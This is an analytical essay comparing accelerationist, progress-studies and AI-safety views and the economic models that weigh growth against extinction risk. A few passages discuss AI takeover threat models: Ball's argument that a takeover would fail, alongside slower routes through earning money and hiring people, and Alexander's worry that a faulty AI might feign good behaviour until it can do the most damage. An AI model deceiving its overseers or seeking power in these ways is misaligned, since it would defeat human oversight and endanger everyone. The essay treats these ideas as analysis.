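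The accelerationist case comes mostly from a few polemics: two essays that Andreessen published in 2023, the founding notes of e/acc, and Chau's *The Enemies of Progress*. These are good evidence of which arguments the writers think will persuade people, but they don't reliably show what the average engineer or investor believes. Andreessen's firm still promotes his second essay. In January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders answer questions about the essay.

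### The cost of waiting

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that only technology can keep economies growing. He names two other sources of growth, population and natural resources, but says that rich countries are losing people and resources are limited. He believes that everything good depends on growth, and that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore calls the deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, the public would lose far more from a delay than investors would.

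Many safety advocates would accept most of this. But the manifesto leaves out the number of people who would die if AI went wrong, which it can do because Andreessen had dismissed that danger four months earlier. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is maths and code that people build, own and control, and that it doesn't want anything because it isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He adds that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong.

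Safety advocates worry about what a capable system would do, whether or not it has feelings, so the toaster argument doesn't answer them. A chess program can beat people without being alive. The literary critic Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, points out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when praising it and as mere code when defending it. The complaint about testing is stronger. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence would also be the last, nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, so the theory would escape that test even if it were false. Researchers can still test smaller predictions, such as whether models deceive the people who train them.

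### What happened to nuclear power

Chau's main example of the harm done by caution is nuclear power. In his essay in From the New World, he attacks well-funded activists who use hypothetical doomsday scenarios and outdated ideas to destroy a young scientific field. He lets readers assume that he means AI safety advocates, then reveals that he is describing the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. Those activists pushed for the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. Chau says they promised sensible guardrails, but the country got what amounted to a fifty-year ban. He similarly argues that drug regulators' delays fill an "invisible graveyard" with patients who died waiting for medicines.

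Fifty years is an exaggeration, since the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012 and both now supply power. But few of the safety advocates who write about nuclear power would defend the commission's record. Yudkowsky and Soares want more reactors. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, called American overregulation of nuclear power "a terrible policy mistake" in her 2024 dialogue with Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress. Collier says she shares an office with about half of Berkeley's AI safety community. She thinks the fear of reactors grew out of reasonable fears about bombs and fallout, and that people who raise an alarm can't easily control how strongly others respond. She can easily imagine her own side making the same mistake with AI.

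The two camps largely agree about what happened but draw different lessons from it. Accelerationists conclude that regulators go too far. Alexander, a reluctant supporter of AI rules, cited the same history as proof that governments can stop an industry. Both lessons may be correct, in which case the precedent is much more useful to people who would be content with something close to a ban than to people who want light rules that remain light.

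Chau also argues that regulation already slows AI. He says that permit requirements delay the power supply for data centres, judges may decide how much copyrighted text companies can train on, and anti-discrimination law restricts what models produce. He criticises researchers who expect advanced AI to arrive whatever governments do, an attitude that the investor Peter Thiel calls "indefinite optimism". But he seems to accept state funding. He credits Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that funded and sped up Covid vaccines, with saving mRNA technology from the fate of nuclear power.

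### Captured rules and a foreign rival

Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture would still apply if AI were dangerous. In his account of "Baptists and Bootleggers", sincere reformers supply the moral case for a law, and the businesses that profit from it get what they want. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI rules to create a cartel of government-approved companies protected from start-ups, and he wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

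This is a serious objection to a licence that only rich companies could afford to apply for, but a weaker one to rules that cover only the largest developers. Andreessen weakens it further by saying that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. As Jacobs notes, Andreessen himself makes more money when AI succeeds. His firm has since put money into election campaigns over AI policy.

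Andreessen drops his objection to government when he turns to China. He writes that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China will achieve global dominance and spread its use of AI for population control to other countries. To prevent this, he wants American companies, scientists and governments to act "in concert". He finds the argument useful in Washington, where mentioning China changes the tone of his meetings, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. Anjney Midha, a partner at his firm, made the same case two years later, according to Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025).

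Andreessen's wish for the government to help win the AI race fits badly with the rest of what he says. He argues that no government could restrict AI without totalitarian methods, because it consists of maths and code and will spread like air. If so, it is hard to see how any country could dominate it for long. And if the loser of the race also loses its way of life, AI is nothing like the toaster he compares it to. His manifesto relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Andreessen makes an exception for AI because the stakes are so high. Safety advocates who dislike regulation make an exception for the same reason, but they want the state to slow AI down.

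### The will of the universe

Andreessen is e/acc's most famous supporter. He added "e/acc" to his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, as 404 Media reported in *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. But he didn't found the movement, and its founders have aims he doesn't share.

A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), which the movement was hostile to from the start. In diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Jezos recalls that he and his friends bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on anyone else who wanted to control their lives.

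Beff Jezos and bayeslord (July 2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beginning with thermodynamics. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

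Their case against regulation uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. In a simple version, each type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a population and grows at a fixed rate *fᵢ*. The average growth rate is *f̄* = Σ*pᵢfᵢ*. Each type's share changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), so types that beat the average become more common. The average itself therefore rises at the rate

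Σ*pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. Jezos and bayeslord infer that a civilisation adapts fastest when many different firms and ideas compete, and that top-down control reduces this variety. They add that officials rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it.

The points about officials are close to Hayek's and don't depend on the physics. The theorem describes what happens when some things multiply faster than others, but it doesn't imply that people will like the ones that spread. It also assumes that the population survives its failures. Yudkowsky worries about a variant that kills everyone, including its competitors, and so leaves nothing to select from. The argument also has a moral gap, because the universe may favour things that nobody should want. One commenter under the notes imagined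 a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body's nutrients would benefit the ecosystem.

Jezos and bayeslord are fairly relaxed about what happens to humans. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, promises that machines will work for people and that the human population will grow to fifty billion or more.

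Many followers may not have thought about any of this. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *What is up with e/acc*, described most of them as apolitical people who like new technology and think slowing AI is equivalent to banning penicillin. Another replied that many were more open about wanting AI to succeed humanity. Safety advocates disagree with the first group about how likely AI is to replace humanity, and with the second about whether that would be bad.

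### Optimists who accept some of the danger

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" claims there has been a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology and life, and lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the campaign's names. Some people who like technology found this offensive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, responded in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that he was a techno-optimist too, and that optimists should work on the risks instead of treating people who recognise them as enemies.

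Crawford calls his version of this view solutionism. He thinks friends of technology should look for its dangers and fix them, because safety is one of the achievements of progress. In the Asterisk dialogue he says there is no single dial of progress, so he is closer to Mowshowitz than to the people Mowshowitz was criticising. He supports testing AI models before release and monitoring them afterwards. He admires Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that began setting standards for electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century and, he says, dramatically reduced fires. But he opposes licences for chips or training runs, worldwide tracking of computing power, and a new agency with the power to approve models.

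He also accepts, in principle, Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means steering invention towards protective technologies and away from dangerous ones. But he complains that people praise the idea in general and rarely work out what it would require in a particular field. Without that work, he says, it turns into calls to slow or halt the whole field.

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc partly addresses this complaint. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in late 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He wants to favour technologies that help people defend themselves without depending on a central authority, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. Andreessen also wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, so the two would build many of the same things. Unlike Buterin, Andreessen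 also wants everything else to be developed as fast as possible.

Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks some of them might work whatever defences people had built. So making AI obedient doesn't make it safe, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be a disaster in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons capable of killing most of humanity. Andreessen says that people will always control AI, and accepts that terrorists will use it. He answers that bioweapons are already illegal and that AI can help the defenders, but prosecution would come too late to prevent the damage from such a recipe, and defences might not prevent it either.

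Nielsen calls for wise optimism, but he is more worried about technology in general than most of the safety writers. He writes that science and technology itself has come to seem the fundamental threat, and that AI makes it urgent. He admits that his belief in recipes for ruin is partly an intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more easily than economists do.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is less worried about catastrophe. His essay *2023* (Ball, 2026) describes techno-optimism as a duty to past and future generations. He strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years, but he thinks a machine that tried to take over the world would fail, even if nobody had built any safeguards into it.

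His reason is that nobody can work out most interesting facts by thinking alone. Ball argues that if a dry planet were about to get an atmosphere and rain, no mind, however powerful, could say exactly where its rivers would be in fifty years without waiting to see. Other knowledge is spread across organisations such as the chipmaker TSMC, where no single employee has all of it. A takeover would require a great deal of both kinds of knowledge, as well as money and the ability to get past many people whose job is to check things.

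Ball also writes, as few accelerationists do, that if he thought an AI system could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery overnight, "I would support banning AI development too." He accepts that a sufficiently dangerous technology would justify a ban, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether AI is one. A weak point in his factual argument is that he expects the experimental bottleneck to protect everyone, yet has long promoted automated laboratories to loosen it by running thousands of experiments in parallel. A slower takeover, in which AI systems spent years earning money and hiring people, would also avoid several of the obstacles he describes.

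Ball doesn't want to be called an anti-doomer either. He expects people to do serious and possibly catastrophic harm with AI. He criticises opponents of the doomers for dismissing any risk that sounds exotic, particularly if taking it seriously would make developers partly responsible for it.

### Progress studies and effective altruism

People in progress studies and effective altruists both regard the Industrial Revolution as one of the best things ever to happen to humanity. Effective altruists are more likely to also point to the hydrogen bomb, as the invention that gave people the means to destroy themselves. People in the progress movement mainly fear that growth will gradually stop, while many effective altruists fear that technology will keep advancing and kill everyone.

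Some of this comes from how far ahead they look. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about 21 times and one growing at 2% doubles about 14 times, so the first ends up more than a hundred times larger. To someone who expects civilisation to last only a few more centuries, few things could matter more than faster growth. Tyler Cowen, one of the founders of progress studies, once guessed half-seriously that it had 700 or 800 years left. But growth at such rates can't continue for thousands of years, because matter and energy would run out. If civilisation could last for millions of years, a faster start matters little compared with survival. This is why longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the distant future, tend to put safety first.

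Time horizons explain less of the dispute about AI than one might expect, though. In the Asterisk dialogue, Collier says that she is not a longtermist and doubts that she could influence the world a million years from now. She worries about what AI might do in the next few decades. Crawford doesn't base his view on a short time horizon either. He says that he is not an altruist and that he wants to enjoy living in a world of progress with everyone he cares about.

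Crawford's movement and effective altruists differ more clearly about whom to trust. Crawford thinks effective altruists are often technocrats, who believe that educated experts run the world and should. He describes his own movement as Hayekian, which means letting lots of people try things and seeing what works. If he is right, many effective altruists don't distrust regulation in general and can support AI rules without going against their principles. Crawford is an outsider describing a rival movement, but Collier's answer partly supports him. She says she has no ideological commitment for or against any particular measure, and she cites aviation as an industry that competent regulators have helped.

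The same difference affects how they handle uncertainty. Crawford says people in his movement often refuse to put a probability on AI catastrophe because too many relevant facts are unknown. Collier also dislikes these numbers, which she says can create a false sense of rigour. But she thinks calling the question unknowable goes too far, because it would mean nobody could tell whether AI was about to transform the world or hardly change it.

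They also spend money differently. Crawford jokes that effective altruists fund a project because a spreadsheet values it at 10,483.5 years of healthy life, while his friends look for brilliant people with crazy ideas. Collier replies that about one life is lost for every $3,000 she diverts from the best global health charities, so she wants a good reason to divert it. But Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, also paid for work on innovation policy and on how to organise science. The two movements sometimes want the same thing for different reasons. Effective altruists like far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, because it might stop an engineered plague, and Crawford likes it because it might eliminate colds and flu.

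Collier says that many effective altruists are "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" at heart. Crawford warns that they would still be "neo-Luddites" in practice if the policies they support stop progress. Neither side can settle the wider argument about labels by describing its feelings, because someone can sincerely love technology and still campaign for a law that holds it back.

### One family, two policies

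Some critics on the left see accelerationists and safety advocates as part of the same ideological family, despite their disagreements. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for what they consider a single bundle of ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, and adherents of both look forward to settling space and creating minds unlike those of present humans.

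*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises the argument with approval. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's ideas about intelligence to early eugenics, and say that most of its supporters dream of creating a mind more rational than any human's. On this account, the bundle offers a choice between utopia and apocalypse, because a technology that could create paradise could also destroy humanity. Fear of apocalypse, they say, makes believers want to build the technology first.

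Parts of the history fit, including Yudkowsky's role in DeepMind's early funding and the departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic. Accelerationists claim the same intellectual origins as safety advocates. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says the movement is really about everything people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists, and speaks favorably of its "radically libertarian slant".

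Silva and Oduro also try to measure what safety researchers care about. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central. The method partly explains why none made it central. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics. It doesn't so easily explain why only eight mentioned race at all. But counting topics can't show that researchers inherited their priorities from eugenicists, since they might have chosen them for other reasons.

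In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, another Asterisk essay, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have a lot in common. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humans could spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to the agreement a medieval peasant would see between Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and in the right to criticise rulers. Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the background assumptions of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to settle space or become posthuman.

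Asterisk is not a neutral source, given where its editor works, but Brennan has found evidence that complicates the charge of Luddism. Torres, a critic of the safety community, has called for people to slow down "or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere for an end to economic growth. Brennan, who defends the community, defends economic growth too. Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than intended, but takes the words at face value and replies that for most of history only half of children lived to fifteen, and now 96% do.

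The two groups' shared origins are good evidence about their older members' attitude toward technology. People who hated technology did not join the Extropians, so it makes little sense to call those who did lifelong Luddites. Shared origins are much weaker evidence about people who arrived later through a policy job or a university group. They also can't show what anyone wants from the government, because people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premises. Yudkowsky, for example, was a transhumanist both when he wanted to hasten the Singularity and when he began to fear it.

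## Models of growth and extinction risk

Economists and philosophers have built several formal models of how to weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction. Critics often treat enthusiasm for growth and fear of AI as contradictory, but in some of these models a sensible planner would want both faster growth and caution about AI. In others, wanting both would be a mistake. The models can't prove their assumptions, but each shows which assumptions a position needs.

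### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known argument for putting safety before speed starts with the potential lives lost through delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. On this reasoning, hardly anything could do more good than speeding up technology.

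Bostrom then reverses the conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays anyone can influence last for years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years would remove 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore says that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

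Only someone who wanted advanced technology very much would count the lives lost without it in trillions per second. But the argument calls for far more caution than most safety advocates want. At the same exchange rate between risk and delay, a rule that reduced extinction risk by one in a million would justify a delay of a thousand years, for any technology, not just AI. The argument also doesn't show that delay makes anyone safer. It supports making an exception for AI only if AI is much riskier than other inventions and waiting would reduce the risk.

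The argument also depends on counting people who may never exist and on not discounting the future. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each, a harm in the same range as poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, they have a strong interest in space being settled quickly, because they could die of old age first.

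### Bets that nobody can repeat

Scott Alexander prefers to think of technology as a long series of bets, and he applies the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Take a bet that pays even money and that a gambler wins 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her money on each round, her wealth grows in the long run at a rate per round of

0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*).

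The best stake is 20%, which makes her wealth grow by about 2% a round. At 40%, her wealth slowly shrinks even though every bet favours her. If she stakes everything each time, she has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. Her average result is still about six times her starting money, compared with one and a half times if she stakes 20%. But the higher average comes entirely from the case in which she wins all ten rounds and ends up with 1,024 times what she started with.

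In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander (2023) responds to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI with the activists who fought nuclear power and left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power, and criticizes ethics boards that delay medical research and reviews that hold up housing on similar grounds. He calls science and technology "great bets" because society mostly recovered from failures such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he argues that a technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, a few people might die in accidents and everyone else would live in abundance. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone would survive is 1 in 1,024.

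The rule suits people who like technology and fear AI, because it treats betting too little as a mistake, as well as betting too much. But AI research consists of thousands of projects, so it is not obviously a single bet. A Kelly bettor would start small and bet more as the results came in. Alexander doubts this approach because a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. If so, early successes would be little evidence that a later, larger bet was safe.

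A civilisation that stops inventing things still has to live with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If together those carry a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Refusing to build AI may then only replace the risk from AI with one that builds up more slowly, particularly if AI could have reduced the other dangers.

The Kelly criterion also makes a hidden assumption about what people value. It maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, whereas a gambler who valued every dollar equally should stake everything on a favourable bet. And since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a strict Kelly bettor would refuse any chance of total ruin, however small. Alexander doesn't go that far. He says that even the first vaccination had some minute chance of killing everyone, and that a world in which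 nobody ever tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". He therefore needs something other than the Kelly criterion to decide how much risk is too much.

### The price of a richer world

The economist Charles Jones found that someone with logarithmic utility might accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction. His result differs so much from Kelly's because he gives death a utility of zero instead of minus infinity, so a large enough gain can outweigh the loss from extinction.

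Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*ᵍᵀ, and the probability that humanity is still alive is *e*⁻ᵟᵀ. People get utility from consumption according to

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1. The constant *ū* makes living better than being dead. The parameter *γ* is the curvature of the function, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

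Society should keep using the AI as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, where *δ* is the annual extinction risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so another year is worthwhile. But *v* rises as people get richer, and at these rates they should stop once it reaches 10. The curvature of the utility function determines how soon that happens.

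| Curvature *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so for every curvature in the table, society should never start. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up".

Curvature matters so much because utility has an upper limit at *γ* = 2. With Jones's numbers and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so life today is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. A jump to infinite consumption would then justify a 14% chance of extinction if the alternative were no growth. If the alternative were 2% annual growth, the acceptable risk would fall to about 7%, because that growth would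 eventually deliver much of the same gain.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises from 7% to 30% at *γ* = 2, and from under 3% to 27% at *γ* = 3. A person who accepts a chance of dying now in return for a lower chance of dying every year afterwards is trading one risk of death for another. Accelerationists who talk about curing diseases therefore have a stronger argument than those who promise wealth.

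Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as more weight is given to the future. If AI also lengthens life, every future generation benefits, and the acceptable risk exceeds 90% in one of Jones's calculations. That calculation assumes the population grows faster when fewer people die, but the acceptable risk is still 50% in a simpler version without discounting, in which life expectancy doubles and births stay constant.

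This seems to contradict Bostrom because Jones compares adopting AI now with never getting the longer lives. If society could get them a century later with less risk, a longtermist would lose very little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that the model omits the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added pauses and safety progress to the model. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pause was optimal under certain settings.

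Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so the risk they would accept would be lower than any of these figures.

### How faster growth could make people safer

Jones assumes that people who don't use the AI are safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this is often wrong. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. In their first model, the chance of catastrophe per year depends on how advanced technology is. Total risk is the annual risk at each level of technology, multiplied by the time civilisation spends at that level and added up over all levels:

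total risk = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology and *Ȧ* the speed at which it advances. Faster progress increases *Ȧ* and so shortens the stay at every dangerous level. A society that stops at any level with some risk will eventually be destroyed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its state in 1924. It might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

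Civilisation can survive in this model only if technology eventually becomes very safe, and the authors don't want to simply assume that it will. They therefore add a government that can give up some consumption in exchange for safety. It chooses a share *x* of potential consumption for people to enjoy, so that *C* = *Ax*, and the annual risk is

*δ* = *δ̄Aᵅxᵝ*, with *β* greater than both *α* and 1.

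In this model, new technology makes life more dangerous if policy stays the same, but society can always reduce the danger by spending all of its new wealth on safety. A poor society won't do this, because it needs the money and has less to lose. As it gets richer, an extra dollar matters less to it and survival matters more, so it spends more and more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after a similar theory about inequality. In a simulation of the model, today's risk is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

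Curvature is crucial here too, because civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if *γ* is greater than 1. Otherwise people remain so eager for more consumption that they never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens however fast the economy grows.

*AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses the model to suggest that faster progress may be safer. But the model's result applies to an acceleration of technology in general, including protective inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen when only a dangerous technology accelerates. Suppose risk at time *t* equals the level of that technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where the divisor represents safety measures that improve regardless of how fast the technology grows. If the technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*,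 total risk over time is finite and people may survive. If it speeds up and grows faster than 1 + *t*, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. People who believe AI is advancing faster than the work on controlling it are worried about this second case.

Acceleration can also fail to lower risk when the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it afterwards. A Russian roulette player who plans six pulls doesn't change the odds of survival by pulling the trigger faster, but does improve them by stopping after two. Without any policy response, acceleration lowers this kind of risk only if running several experiments at once is safer than running them in sequence. A good policy response makes acceleration more likely to help, but the effect is still ambiguous in the model.

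Their model also assumes a competent government, which chooses *x* correctly at every moment. Growth makes people safer largely because it brings forward the day when, as they put it, "regulation is severe". They suggest that Andreessen's manifesto might express the view that *x* should never fall far below one, and say that nothing in their paper supports that view. An accelerationist who thinks regulators always fail can't rely on the Kuznets curve, because regulation makes the curve turn down.

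Others doubt that wealth would make governments careful. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, a fear people can have however rich they are. According to a forum summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model made consumption the source of danger, when technology is the more likely source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that risk rises with technology, and believe this answers Thorstad. The change doesn't address rivalry between countries, which remains the more serious objection for AI.

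A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried that the argument fails if AI makes the peak level of risk high enough. In the basic model, it is still safer to get through a high peak quickly, if society has to go through it at all. But people who care mainly about the next few generations might prefer to avoid the rise in risk altogether, because with a steady risk of 0.1% a year, catastrophe is certain eventually but takes a thousand years on average.

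Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put their conclusion more strongly in a later version, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But they wrote in the earlier version that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests directing scientific effort towards goals other than speed, without slowing science as a whole. A safety advocate who wants more growth, more vaccines and tight rules on frontier AI could accept nearly all of these conclusions.

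### The interests of people alive today

In 2023 Matthew Barnett wanted AI to be regulated carefully, but he now favours accelerating it. He thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty. He also argues that Bostrom's 2003 calculation doesn't fit AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that killed everyone would survive and could build a civilisation of their own. Barnett says human extinction caused by AI would be a disaster for eight billion people, but not for the long future of intelligence.

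If so, one should compare the people AI might kill with the people it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI ended nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. If the cures took decades to develop and distribute, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

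Barnett does not expect a pause to achieve even that. He thinks the danger is very low, and that people made cars, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong. Safety advocates reply that the first serious failure with AI may leave no chance to fix anything. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that people find it harder to adapt when change is fast, so his belief in learning from experience could support a slower pace. Another suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, while holding back general ones. Barnett answered that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More research money in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks only general-purpose AI workers could drive progress that broad,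 and that the same abilities make them dangerous. Grace, by contrast, thinks task-specific AI could provide many of the benefits.

Barnett's argument about replacement is weaker than the rest of his case because it requires confidence that the AI systems' civilisation would be worth having. Even with a one-in-ten chance that it would contain nothing of value, Bostrom's exchange rate would fall from ten million years of delay per percentage point to one million, which still favours caution. Barnett's better defence is that a delay has to change the long-run outcome and not just postpone it, which is hard to show for any policy.

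Bostrom has since worked out the case for people alive today in much more detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive is going to die without some medical breakthrough. He supposes that people have forty years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their annual chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400. If the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *P*, satisfies

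(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If the gain were only twenty extra years, the limit would be about 33%.

This choice leaves out the option most safety advocates want, waiting until the technology is safer. When Bostrom adds it, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He recommends delay when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady but not rapid progress, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and people gain little by waiting if research barely moves. When the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. For many settings he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

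Some of this haste may come from his timing model's assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. For people to live another forty years on average, that chance has to be 2.5% a year. This is about three times the actual death rate, because most deaths come late in life. A model that uses this rate overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause.

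What Bostrom wrote in 2026 doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2003, because he was answering a different moral question. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had also planned to analyse the goal of minimising existential risk, but had left that for future work that "might never get done". In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he described the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more complicated ethics. He also agreed that ordinary people care about things his calculation leaves out, such as whether the world ends.

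### Where the camps part

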